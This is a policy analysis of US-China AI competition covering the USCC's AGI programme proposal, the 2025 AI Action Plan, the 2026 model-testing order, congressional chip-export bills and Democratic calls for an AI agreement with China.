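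The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed the missing evidence on the day the report was published. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely wrote that the report mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it, and argued that China's 2017 targets for the size of its AI industry suggested ordinary industrial growth. Lovely also pointed out that the Commission had referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and had called OpenAI a model. These technical mistakes do not refute the recommendation, but they suggest that the Commission had not studied the technology very carefully.

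Kuiken defended the proposal as a precaution. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for American intelligence agencies to find that it was ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite US controls on chip exports. The release made a surprise seem more plausible, though it did not show that the Chinese government had an AGI programme.

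Almost no evidence could count against Kuiken's argument, because if China does not appear to be racing, it might be hiding the race. The Commission reasoned this way about quantum computers in 2025, when it presumed that China was racing to build machines that could break encryption and was probably concealing its most advanced work. Lovely compared the AGI claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union actually had four, and the United States had dozens.

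Later evidence has mostly supported the critics' view of what the Chinese government wants. Luong (2026), a member of the Commission's own staff, explains in *Two Loops* that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable AI that need not match human intelligence. Chinese policy aims to spread such systems through factories and other workplaces. Chan (2026) told the House's China committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal.

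The United States also appears to be far ahead of China in AI spending. Luong cites estimates that four American companies made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, while China's major cloud providers made less than $40 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending as high as $98 billion.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said it is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about going further, to superintelligence. Luong also leaves open whether China prefers its current approach or has adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If the shortage is the reason, China's goals could change when it gets more chips.

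The Commission has had trouble learning about China's intentions firsthand. A delegation led by Kuiken went to China in July 2026, the Commission's first visit in seven years, but could not get many of the meetings it wanted. Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, quoted the technology analyst Denis Simon as saying that China sees the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder.

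### The case against a race, and the replies

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke rival countries. China would almost certainly notice the data centres, and would see such a huge programme as an attempt to gain lasting control over China. It might speed up its own work or try to stop the American project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by bombing the data centres.

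Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this threat could keep the peace. Each country would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They still wanted the United States to compete, including by making more advanced chips at home and keeping them away from rivals.

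One reply is that sabotage may be too difficult for the threat of it to deter anyone. China would have to recognise the decisive training run in time, and developers could spread the work over several sites and keep copies. An attack on American soil could also start a war. Supporters of a government programme can also argue that private companies are already trying to build AGI, and that China might feel just as threatened if one of them succeeded. Even so, an official programme with military priority for supplies would make it much harder for Washington to deny seeking a strategic advantage.

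The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whose comment Obsolete reprinted, asked what the United States would do after winning. Other countries would learn that AGI was possible and could copy or steal much of the method, so an American lead might last only a year or two. To keep it, the United States might have to sabotage Chinese projects or threaten force. Supporters could answer that AGI would speed up American research enough to widen the lead, or that even one year would help make the technology safe. Neither answer is certain, and the Commission offered no plan for using a lead.

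Kuiken responded to fears about losing control of AGI by saying he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", though he acknowledged there would be risks to confront along the way. His argument is about which government should have AGI, and does not address the possibility that neither government could control it.

### The Genesis Mission

Congress has not passed a law to create or fund the AGI programme. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it only told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study very advanced AI, including AGI. Private investment has also weakened the case for public money. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, and the four American companies in Luong's comparison invested around ten times the adjusted amount in 2025 alone.

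President Trump used the Manhattan Project comparison for a different programme. On 24 November 2025 he signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directs the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, train AI models on that data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the system working on one of them.

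| | Commission's proposal, 2024 | Genesis Mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build AGI first | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Who does the work | Leading AI, cloud and data centre companies under multiyear contracts | National laboratories, with companies and universities as partners |
| Authority | New law and funding from Congress | Executive order, using money Congress makes available |
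| Top priority for supplies | Yes, through a DX rating | No |

The Commission may have had some influence on the order. Its members took the 2024 report to legislators and officials, and Trump later appointed Helberg to a senior post at the State Department. But the comparison to the Manhattan Project was already popular among Trump's allies. In July 2024, four months before the Commission's report, the Washington Post reported that some of them had drafted an order to launch "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. By February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling AI a second Manhattan Project.

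The Genesis order also has none of the distinctive features of the Commission's proposal. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise aimed at American dominance without a government project to build AGI. So the recommendation probably reflected a mood already strong in Washington and made it more respectable, but it did not cause the policies that followed.

### The Commission's advice in 2025 and 2026

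The published proposals on advanced technology in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) did not repeat the call for an AGI programme. The Commission instead proposed a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. One recommendation on technology competition with China is classified, so it may repeat the call.

The Commission's main AI proposals in 2025 concerned chips. It wanted the Commerce Department to require technology that tracks where exported chips go. For some sensitive exports to China, it wanted to replace a "presumption of denial" with a "policy of denial", which Breaking Defense (2025) described as more stringent. It also wanted the most powerful chips that could still legally go abroad to stay under American control, with foreign customers renting access to them over the cloud. Less than a month later, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200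 chip to China, which shows that the Commission's advice has little influence when a president disagrees.

Of these proposals, a policy of denial would rule out offering China chip licences in return for limits, while tracking chips would help verify an AI agreement. Renting could make chip access a safer concession for Washington, since an American provider could cut it off if China cheated. China would probably value rented access less for the same reason.

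The Commission published its next report on 18 November 2026, the day Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet President Xi. It made 30 recommendations, and the main ones on AI, as summarised by Radio Free Asia (2026), were:

- independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, when Americans use them for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data, with fuller disclosure of where models come from
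- a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips to China certify that the sales will not take manufacturing or AI capacity the United States needs
- an "American Data Initiative" to manage federal data, along with a ban on transferring sensitive personal data to people under the jurisdiction of China or other adversaries, even if the person concerned agrees

That August, Kuiken had called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation. The change reflects a different account of how China might win. In 2024 the Commission worried that China would build AGI first. By 2026 it also worried that China would use AI more widely and collect better industrial data, and Luong argues that controls on advanced chips are poorly suited to stopping this.

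### How a declared race weakens the case for limits

If Congress had adopted the 2024 recommendation, acquiring AGI would have become a goal in federal law. A sole executive agreement to stop short of AGI would have conflicted with that law, so the president would have needed a treaty or a new statute. Companies with multiyear contracts would have lobbied against either, and so would senators from states where those companies were building data centres.

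Even without a law, the idea of a race makes limits on AI harder to defend. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, a single undetected violation could be decisive, so senators will demand stricter verification. China could also suspect that the United States was proposing limits to preserve its own lead.

The newer worry about data and adoption does not solve the problem, because the two countries depend on large training runs to different degrees. By Luong's figures for 2025, the largest American run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶ computing operations, about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have blocked Grok 4 but let Alibaba train a model with more than six times the computation used for Qwen3-Max. Senators could reasonably have objected that the same cap for both countries would have stopped only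 the American company.

A government programme could help an agreement because a president can halt a federal project more easily than several private ones, and inspectors would have fewer developers to watch. It could also give China a reason to bargain, much as NATO's deployment of new missiles in Europe in 1983 put pressure on the Soviet Union before the INF Treaty. But while missiles can be dismantled after a deal, destroying a data centre after a programme has produced AGI would not remove the copies or the knowledge of how to build it. Any bargain would therefore have to come before the programme succeeded.

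## The 2025 AI Action Plan and its goal of dominance

President Trump's White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with the words "Winning the Race" above the title. The plan made global dominance the goal of American AI policy. Opponents of an agreement with China can quote that goal against almost any shared limit, because a limit could stop the United States from extending its lead. But the plan consists of recommendations, and Trump has not always followed them.

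### Dominance and the three pillars

Trump ordered the plan three days after returning to office. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then the special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the president's national security adviser. They wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In their view, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits.

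The AI Action Plan compares the AI race to the space race. The space race had a recognisable finish, a landing on the Moon, but the plan does not specify a point at which the United States would have won in AI and could safely slow down.

The plan has three pillars:

- Innovation: cut regulation, steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, support open-weight models and spread AI through the government and the armed forces.
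- Infrastructure: speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, and expand the electricity grid.
- International diplomacy and security: export American AI, tighten chip controls, counter Chinese influence and test frontier models for security risks.

The plan recommends that the Commerce Department collect proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards. The packages would go to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warns that countries unable to buy from the United States would turn to its rivals.

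The plan would deny advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. It recommends using location features on chips to check that the chips are not in "countries of concern", and adding export controls on components of chipmaking machines. Washington would press its allies to adopt the same controls, using tariffs if necessary.

The plan also accuses international bodies, including the United Nations and the G20, of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, or of letting Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition. It recommends that American diplomats argue for a different approach in these bodies. It neither proposes talks with China on limiting AI nor rules them out.

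### Recommendations and orders

The plan has no legal force of its own. Its proposals appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* counts 90 of them. Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan came out, according to the White House's *AI Action Plan* website. They covered AI exports, permits for data centres and what the administration called "woke AI" in the federal government. Only the export order came from the plan's international pillar.

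| Subject | What the plan recommends | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | Full-stack packages for allies and partners | Executive order the same day |
| Chip controls | Location checks, new controls on chipmaking components, pressure on allies | No order that day; Trump agreed to some chip sales to China |
| International bodies | Argue for American approaches and counter Chinese influence | No order that day; rejected global governance at the UN in September 2025 |
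| Frontier risks | Government tests in partnership with developers | No order that day; executive order on voluntary testing in June 2026 |

Trump's chip decisions show that the plan did little to bind him. In the month it was released, he reversed course and pledged to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China, according to *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In December he approved sales of Nvidia's H200.

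### What an agreement could use

The plan warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer.

The plan recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, work with developers to test their frontier models for such risks. CAISI would also examine adversaries' models for backdoors, and intelligence agencies would collect information on foreign frontier AI projects.

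An agreement with China could build on this work. If both governments ran similar tests, they could agree that certain results should delay a model's release, without limiting how much computing power either country used. Location checks on chips could help verify a limit on computing power. Intelligence on foreign projects could be used to check compliance, as satellites were for the 1972 missile freeze, though a training run is much harder to see than a missile silo.

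CAISI's access to unreleased models is the weak point. American companies share theirs voluntarily, and CAISI would see Chinese ones only if China agreed to share them.

### The rejection of global governance

On 24 September 2025 Kratsios presented the plan to the UN Security Council. A Chinese vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before him, according to the UN transcript. Ma wanted the UN to play the central role in governing AI and said AI must remain under human control. He also criticised "high fences", echoing a common Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

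Kratsios then said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He called "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" ideological fixations.

This went further than the plan, which recommended arguing for American views inside international bodies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Kratsios wanted to minimise the role of those bodies. It added that China's leaders see UN governance as a chance to blunt American leadership in AI, so American suspicion of the UN process has some basis.

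Kratsios praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and did not reject agreements between governments. A month later, in the *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), American diplomats told a UN committee that global control of AI was counterproductive but that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements".

Jacob Helberg, a former USCC commissioner who is now a senior State Department official, made a similar distinction in June 2026. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". He also described discussions about coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure, but the administration had not yet made a decision.

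A direct agreement with China would therefore fit the administration's position better than a global one, but verification would be harder to arrange. The Iran deal relied on inspectors from the IAEA, an international agency, while an AI agreement that avoided such bodies would have to let American and Chinese officials inspect each other's data centres.

### Why any limit can look like a concession

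Equal limits can benefit two countries that want to reduce a danger they share. But a country that wants dominance judges a limit by how it affects its lead. With that goal, the United States would count an agreement that narrowed its lead as a loss, even if the agreement made both countries safer.

An agreement's effect on the AI gap between the two countries would depend on its design. Under a ceiling on capability, the leading country would stop first and the other could catch up. A pause of equal length would in principle preserve the gap, although China could use the time to make more chips or copy American methods. Supporters would have to explain this difference to senators, while opponents could call either version a concession and quote the president's own strategy.

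The plan's supporters think a US lead in AI is worth protecting from regulation. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, described beating China as the administration's top priority and the freedom to innovate and invest as the key to winning.

Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, challenges that reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are racing, and asks whether dropping safety rules makes the winner more secure. It does so only if the lead lasts, regulation substantially slows innovation, and the extra speed improves security more than the lost safeguards would have.

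Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so an advantage gained by dropping safeguards may disappear quickly. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Without oversight, dangerous capabilities spread to adversaries and criminals, while competition pushes developers to release systems they cannot control. Abiri argues that the race has reduced international coordination to "toothless declarations of principle".

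The figures on the performance gap are not conclusive, because models can score about the same on a test while one country has far more computing power, as the United States did in 2025. Supporters of the race could also argue that a shrinking lead is a reason to move faster and tighten chip controls. But Abiri's argument weakens the charge that every limit is a concession, because the United States would lose little by giving up a few months' advantage if China would soon have caught up anyway.

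### The case for a hawkish president

A president with a hawkish record may find it easier to make an agreement, because opponents cannot easily call such a president soft on China. The usual example is Nixon, a long-standing anti-communist who visited Beijing in February 1972 and three months later signed a missile freeze with Moscow that met almost no opposition in the Senate.

Senate Republicans were far more willing to back George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty than Obama's New START, and they might likewise accept an AI limit from Trump that they would reject from a Democrat. Since Democrats have usually supported arms control treaties, a Republican president who won over his own party could plausibly reach 67 votes.

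But Trump's party does not always follow him, as Republican criticism of his 2026 memorandum with Iran showed.

Nixon also wanted his agreements and argued for them in public. A hawkish reputation can reassure senators that a president has not given away too much, but Trump would still have to explain why the country needs a limit, and in 2026 he argued that it did not.

### The June 2026 order on model testing

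Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called it off hours beforehand. He said he did not want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Sacks, who had by then left his post, and other technology leaders had reportedly called him to object (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

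He signed a weaker version on 2 June. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the final order cut this to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing process with these steps:

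1. The government develops a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government may together choose which partners get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

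Companies can decline to take part. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, and it still names "global AI dominance" as a goal. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that CAISI was already doing such tests under voluntary agreements with major developers. The process began under Biden. The new order gave testing the president's public support and brought in the NSA.

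An agreement with China would need a similar way to decide which models it covered. But the NSA benchmark measures only cyber abilities, and the United States would be reluctant to share a classified test with China. The order also gives no agency the power to make a company delay a model, so Congress would still have to grant it.

Wang Daning (2026), a Chinese military commentator writing for the news site China Military Online, saw the order as another attempt to keep American dominance. He called it a compromise between innovation and security, and argued that its rules for choosing trusted partners would let Washington export American safety standards and build an exclusive club. American officials could expect similar suspicion if they proposed their own tests as the basis for an agreement.

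### Trump's remarks in September 2026

In September several heads of AI companies called for slower development or more government oversight. Trump rejected their warnings in social media posts on 14 September. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also claimed that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres.

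Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Trump accused Democrats of stoking fears about AI and put those fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments. His comments could damage an agreement more than the Action Plan did. A Republican senator can vote for a limit and still want the United States to win, but would find it harder to support a treaty against a danger that the party's leader has called a Democratic hoax.

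Not every Republican leader dismissed the risks. The day after Trump's posts, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Deseret News, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*, 2026). Thune's condition would allow safety tests that delayed companies only slightly, but probably not a cap that stopped the largest American training runs.

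On 24 September, before meeting President Xi at the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But by 26 September the two governments had agreed to begin an AI dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

### How far the goal has constrained policy

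The goal of dominance has limited Trump's regulation of American companies more than his dealings with China. He allowed chip sales to China even though the plan's reasoning weighed against them, and he agreed to talks two days after playing down the need for any change. At home, he cited the American lead when he called off the May order. The version he later signed cut the testing period by two-thirds and left testing voluntary.

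Business interests could explain much of this pattern. Nvidia gained from the chip sales, and technology leaders had lobbied against the stronger order. But lobbying cannot fully explain why Trump refused the oversight that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for in September. By then he seems to have seen the AI boom as his own achievement and warnings about AI as an attack on it.

A binding limit on training would be much harder to reconcile with the plan than talks or chip sales, because it would restrict the companies the plan was meant to free. Trump could still try to present such a limit as a victory that locked in America's lead, and many Republicans might follow him. A Democratic successor would have less room to present the same agreement that way, because Republican senators could hold that president to the standard of dominance that Trump had been free to redefine.

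## Congress on Chinese AI: bills, letters and the vote count

Members of Congress from both parties often say the United States has to win an AI contest with China. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that senators of both parties at a June hearing wanted to keep the American lead, and quotes Republican Jim Banks of Indiana as saying that no contest mattered more for the country's future. Congress would not necessarily reject an AI agreement with China, however. Its bills on Chinese AI mostly try to keep American technology out of China or Chinese technology out of the United States. That is a separate issue from whether both countries should accept limits, and in September 2026 dozens of Democrats asked for talks or an agreement.

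### The Wolf Amendment of 2011

Congress can block cooperation with China by refusing to fund it, without voting on an agreement. It has done this in space policy since April 2011 with the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. The amendment bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, unless a later law specifically allows it. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors.

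Later versions added an exception that lets NASA go ahead with a project if it tells Congress in advance and certifies that the work will not pass on technology or data with security implications and will not knowingly involve Chinese officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. NASA used the exception in 2023 so that researchers it funds could apply to study Moon samples from a Chinese mission.

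The White House science office tested the ban almost immediately, when its officials took part in talks with a Chinese delegation in Washington in May 2011. The Justice Department defended them, concluding that Congress cannot use its control of spending to decide whom the president sends to conduct diplomacy. The Government Accountability Office disagreed and found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. That autumn Congress cut the science office's budget by about a third.

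Congress could write a similar ban for AI that covered CAISI's model testers and the Energy Department's national laboratories. If the Justice Department was right, the president could still send diplomats to Beijing. But diplomats cannot test models or work out how to inspect data centres. The agencies that can would probably obey the ban, as NASA has, so the president might be able to sign an agreement but not carry it out.

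Such a ban would also be hard to remove. The Wolf Amendment lasts only as long as the spending law that contains it, yet Congress has kept renewing it, even in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers. Someone would have to argue for cooperating with China to get it dropped, and few members have much to gain from that.

### Senator Hawley's bill to cut AI ties

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a much wider ban on 29 January 2025, two days after alarm about DeepSeek's R1 model had sent American technology shares down sharply. Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit:

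- imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China
- American investment in Chinese AI development
- AI research by Americans in China or with Chinese institutions

Offenders under the bill could face up to 20 years in prison. Critics pointed out that downloading a Chinese model might count as importing one. A joint safety study by an American laboratory and a Chinese university would probably be illegal too, so the bill would cut off much of the technical contact that an agreement needs.

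Hawley introduced his bill without a co-sponsor, and other critics of China focused on narrower bills on chips. His bill is therefore weak evidence of what Congress as a whole wants.

Hawley supports some limits on AI. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release. He seems to distrust American AI companies as well as China. If an agreement included strong verification and no chip sales, he might be easier to persuade than a Republican who simply opposes regulation.

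### The chip export bills

Congress has come closest to acting on exports of AI chips. In 2025 Banks sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to have the act removed from the annual defence bill. Sponsors want to attach their proposals to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

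In 2026 supporters of chip controls tried again with three bills.

| Bill | Leading senators | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (Republican) | Ban sales of chips of the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton (Republican) | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported advanced chips, and reports when a chip is diverted |
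| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch (Republicans), Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim (Democrats) | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and apply US controls to allied companies if their governments do not adopt similar ones within 150 days |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). In July, Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). The other two bills were expected to be added (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense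 Authorization*), but the full Senate had put off its vote until after the November elections.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, removing the last obstacle among the negotiators (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill. As of 4 December, they were expected to release the final text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it.

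Most of the resistance has come from outside Congress. In September, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, arguing that tracking would make foreign customers distrust American products. Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes the lithography machines used to print chips, and negotiators softened the rules on servicing those machines. Congress has been more hawkish on chips than President Trump, whose administration has loosened some chip controls while claiming to run the strictest export regime in modern history.

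If the three bills pass, they will change what a president can offer China. Blackwell-class chips would be among the most attractive things the United States could trade for limits on Chinese AI, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent the president from offering them until about the middle of 2028. The president would have more freedom with older chips, because Congress could block a licence only by passing a law that survives a veto.

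The Chip Security Act would require by law the kind of location checks that could help verify an agreement. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that lets the US government audit the location of their processors. This would help track American chips, but not those China makes itself.

None of the three bills limits what American companies can train or stops the president from negotiating such limits, so a senator can vote for all three and still support an AI treaty.

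### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, shifted their attention from China's chip purchases to its freely available AI models. Their joint investigation, announced in the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

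The chairmen found, in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that Chinese models were spreading because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. They accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. They compared the problem to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its products, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove them.

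The report's recommendations fall under five headings, none of which mentions negotiating with China: building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, sharing information about threats, punishing the copying of American models, and working with allies on lasting rules.

This is good evidence of how Republican China specialists see the issue. Members who believe Chinese companies are stealing American capabilities will doubt that China would honour an AI agreement, and will want much stronger proof of compliance than a promise. Moolenaar and Garbarino also believe China is releasing open-weight models as part of a strategy to make other countries dependent on it, so they would probably expect Beijing to resist any limit on those releases.

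But the report also describes a danger that the United States cannot easily address alone. The newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can reportedly build complete cyberattack tools without human help, at about the level of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity and some other critical areas.

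Washington could ban Chinese models from American power stations, but the ban would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using one to attack them. A rule against releasing models above a certain level of cyber ability would address this directly, and it would need China's consent. Neither chairman has proposed such a rule, but a president seeking Republican votes for one could quote their report.

### What Democrats asked for in September 2026

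President Xi was due at the White House on 24 September, and congressional Democrats sent the administration two letters about AI in the week before he arrived. The first, dated 18 September, went to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led it with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, and 26 other Democrats signed it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), they wanted a continuing dialogue with four aims:

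- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a permanent channel for use in an AI emergency and for reporting unusual events
- action against the spread of advanced AI capabilities to third parties
- contact between American and Chinese safety researchers

The third aim covers much the same danger as the Republican chairmen's warning about Zhipu. The fourth aim is the kind of contact Hawley's bill would restrict.

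On 23 September, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to President Trump calling for a formal agreement on how the United States and China develop, test and use frontier models. They asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026).

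The senators compared the task to the US-Soviet nuclear talks, which produced agreements that each side could verify despite their hostility. They thought safeguards in both countries were too weak. American testing before release was voluntary, and they were unsure how consistently China applied its own rules. They also wanted Congress to keep working on domestic safeguards during the talks, so that diplomacy would not become a reason to delay them.

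Whether a "formal agreement" needs a vote in Congress depends on its form. The demand for verification was more specific, and it addresses the objection that did most to turn moderate Republicans against the test ban treaty in 1999.

The 17 senators who signed made up a little over a third of the Democratic caucus at the time. Eleanor Holmes Norton, one of the House letter's 29 signers, represents Washington, D.C., and cannot vote on the House floor. That leaves 45 of the 535 voting members of Congress, about 8%, who signed one of the two letters, and none were Republicans. Many members who did not sign may agree, since such letters often circulate for only a few days. But asking for talks is easier than voting for a limit that costs American companies money.

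### How a member can favour both chip controls and an agreement

On the day Van Hollen's letter went out, Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, held a news conference to demand tighter chip controls. He accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, who had signed the letter and supports all three chip bills, joined him at the news conference.

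Warren can consistently support both chip controls and an agreement if the two serve different purposes. Controls slow China down even if talks fail, while an agreement would restrain both countries. If the two countries reach an agreement, controls would also make it harder for China to build a secret project large enough to matter, because it would have fewer advanced chips. Similarly, in the 2010 New START vote, some senators supported limits on nuclear weapons only alongside more money for the American arsenal.

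Chip controls can also give Washington something to bargain with, but only if the president can relax them. Warren wants Congress to set chip policy by law so that the president cannot trade it away in talks with Xi. The president would then have to offer China something else or ask Congress for permission to relax the controls.

China might then ask what it gains from an agreement. Its embassy has condemned the chip bills, and Chinese officials could see a proposed pause as an attempt to freeze an American advantage that the controls helped create. Democrats who want both policies would eventually have to say which controls they would relax, and in exchange for what. Otherwise they would be relying on China's fear of advanced AI to make it negotiate.

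### How Republicans responded

Trump had rejected limits on AI development in a speech at the United Nations shortly before the senators wrote, according to *Politico* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Greek news site Enikos. He saw AI as crucial to American technological superiority. White House spokesman Kush Desai did respond to Schumer on chips, accusing Democrats of having done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies go abroad.

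Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, was more open to talks. He welcomed the meeting between Trump and Xi and noted that Bessent had discussed AI directly with China's vice premier. But he thought China was ahead in putting AI to use, and said it was "very important that we continue to lead", quoted in IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). This is close to the condition John Thune has set for any guardrails. Such senators could probably support an emergency channel or shared tests, though neither Daines nor Thune has endorsed a pause.

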